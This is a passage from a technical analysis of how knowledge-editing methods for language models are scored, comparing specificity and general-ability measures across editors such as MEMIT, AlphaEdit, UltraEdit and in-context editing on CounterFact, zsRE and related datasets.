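Jeong and colleagues provide a check that does not involve λ. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama, they measured token agreement with the pre-edit model, KL divergence at the answer tokens and general ability. General ability is an average over five benchmarks covering mathematics, exam questions, question answering, sentiment and translation. OVERTONE, like LocFT-BF, is a fine-tuning method.

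| Editor | Token agreement | KL divergence | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 100% | 0 | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8% | 1.1 | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4% | 4.5 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9% | 10.1 | 41.9 |
| OVERTONE | 1.8% | 9.7 | 42.5 |
| ROME | 1.0% | 13.9 | 17.5 |

Token agreement and KL divergence rank the editors in the same order in 13 of 15 pairs. However, an editor can preserve more predictions than another and still do more damage to general ability. UltraEdit changed about 94% of the predictions on unedited facts but left the average score on general-ability benchmarks almost unchanged. AlphaEdit preserved more than twice as many predictions, but the model lost over half its general ability.

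A specificity score can therefore measure the neighbouring facts accurately but give little information about the rest of the model. An editor can do most of its damage to an edited fact's neighbours and very little elsewhere, as UltraEdit seems to, or it can do the reverse.

### Do editors keep their rank on another dataset?

Liu and colleagues also argue that an editor's strengths should carry over between datasets, so a good score should rank the editors similarly on MCF and zsRE. The table gives τ between the two rankings, where +1 means the order is the same.

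| Score | Llama | GPT-2 XL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Sample-level accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| "T-acc" | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The row labelled "T-acc" does not seem to describe token-level accuracy on both datasets, because the paper gives no token-level results for MCF. Ranking the editors by comparison accuracy on MCF and by token-level accuracy on zsRE, with the unedited model included as an eleventh entry, reproduces the figure of −0.09. If that is how Liu and colleagues computed it, they changed the score and the dataset at the same time. The near-zero result is a good reason not to assume that the two specificity columns of an ordinary results table measure the same thing, but it can't show that either score would rank editors inconsistently if used on both datasets.

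Sample-level accuracy is the same measure on both datasets, so its low figures are more informative. But for GPT-2 XL on zsRE, it is so close to zero that most of the ranking is noise.

Some of the other figures depend on very small differences. MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT are within 0.2 points of each other on MCF comparison accuracy for Llama, so their order could easily change with a new sample of questions. Including the unedited model raises the figures for the recommended measures here too, since it ranks first on both datasets by definition. Leaving it out lowers the figure for KL divergence on Llama from 0.75 to 0.70.

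An accurate score also may not need to rank an editor the same on both datasets. MCF tests facts closely related to edits that insert false facts, while zsRE tests facts unrelated to edits that insert true ones. An editor could preserve unrelated facts well and closely related ones badly, so its rank should then differ between the two.

### Scoring the same editors in several ways

Pohl and colleagues changed only the scoring method and kept the dataset fixed. They compared four editors on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL:

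- MEMIT;
- LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights;
- an in-context editor, which leaves the model alone and writes the edited facts in front of every prompt;
- a context retriever, which does the same with only the four edits most similar to the prompt.

They drew 2,048 examples from each of four datasets (zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits) and made the edits in batches of 16. MQuAKE tests conclusions that follow from several facts together, and RippleEdits tests the consequences of an edit and whether the model forgets other facts. They scored all four datasets token by token and by searching 20 tokens of generated text for the expected answer. They also scored CounterFact by comparison.

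Their scores combine questions about edited and unedited facts, so they measure an editor's overall performance instead of specificity alone. These are the results for GPT-J on the two older datasets:

| Dataset and scoring | In-context | Retriever | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, token by token | 76.4% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 27.8% |
| zsRE, text search | 65.6% | 61.9% | 62.9% | 65.3% | 6.6% |
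| CounterFact, token by token | 39.1% | 36.5% | 31.2% | 35.6% | 9.5% |
| CounterFact, text search | 51.1% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| CounterFact, comparison | 79.4% | 80.0% | 86.6% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

Pohl and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly rank the editors in the same way, with a few notable exceptions. A count of pairs supports this for token-by-token scoring and text search, which agree on the order of 38 of the 48 pairs of editors across the four datasets and two models. Comparison scoring agrees less with the other two. On CounterFact, it matches token-by-token scoring on only five of 12 pairs and text search on seven.

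Most of the disagreement concerns MEMIT, which ranks first of the four editing methods by comparison accuracy on both models. Pohl and colleagues write that it ranks last by the other two measures, but in their figures it ranks last only by per-token accuracy. By text search it is third, just ahead of LoRA.

They suspect that comparison scoring favours MEMIT. A possible reason is that the in-context editor and the retriever also put edited statements in front of questions about neighbours. On CounterFact+, adding such a statement lowered even the unedited GPT-J's comparison accuracy by 20 points. MEMIT adds no text, so it avoids this loss.

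Their tests of side effects suggest that the advantage is partly justified. They tested the edited models on a range of general language tasks, two of which showed clear differences between the editors. One of these was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The table compares LAMBADA accuracy with the comparison score on CounterFact after batches of 2,048 edits.

| Editor | GPT-J, comparison | GPT-J, LAMBADA | GPT-2 XL, comparison | GPT-2 XL, LAMBADA |
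|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 83.3% | 66.8% | 74.9% | 50.5% |
| Retriever | 78.1% | 66.0% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| In-context | 58.1% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 48.6% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Unedited | 61.4% | 68.3% | 59.6% | 51.2% |

The four editors rank in the same order on both tests for both models. With only four editors, this could be a coincidence, and MEMIT and the retriever differ very little on LAMBADA. The in-context editor's comparison score is also lowered because 2,048 edits do not fit in these models' context windows. Token-by-token scoring on zsRE matches the LAMBADA order for GPT-2 XL but not for GPT-J, where LoRA (68.6%) scores well above the in-context editor (50.2%) although LoRA damaged the model far more.

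Whether editing seems to help can depend on the scoring method. On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J scores 35.3% token by token, lower than after editing with any of the four editors, but 54.3% by text search, higher than after editing with any of them. By design, the dataset includes questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, and editing can only lower accuracy on those.

Pohl and colleagues also checked text search against human raters, who judged whether the first answer in each generated text was correct. They chose 150 of the 200 examples because they were difficult, meaning that the expected answer first appeared in the second half of at least one editor's 64-token output. With outputs of 24 tokens, text search agreed with the raters on 88% to 92% of responses, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used as a judge agreed on 90% to 96%, and a 7-billion-parameter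 Mistral model on 63% to 76%.

False matches became more common once the text was longer than about 30 tokens. In one example, the question was where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was "Rome". GPT-J wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and then added, wrongly, that he was born in Rome. The search counted the answer as correct because the false birthplace matched the expected answer.
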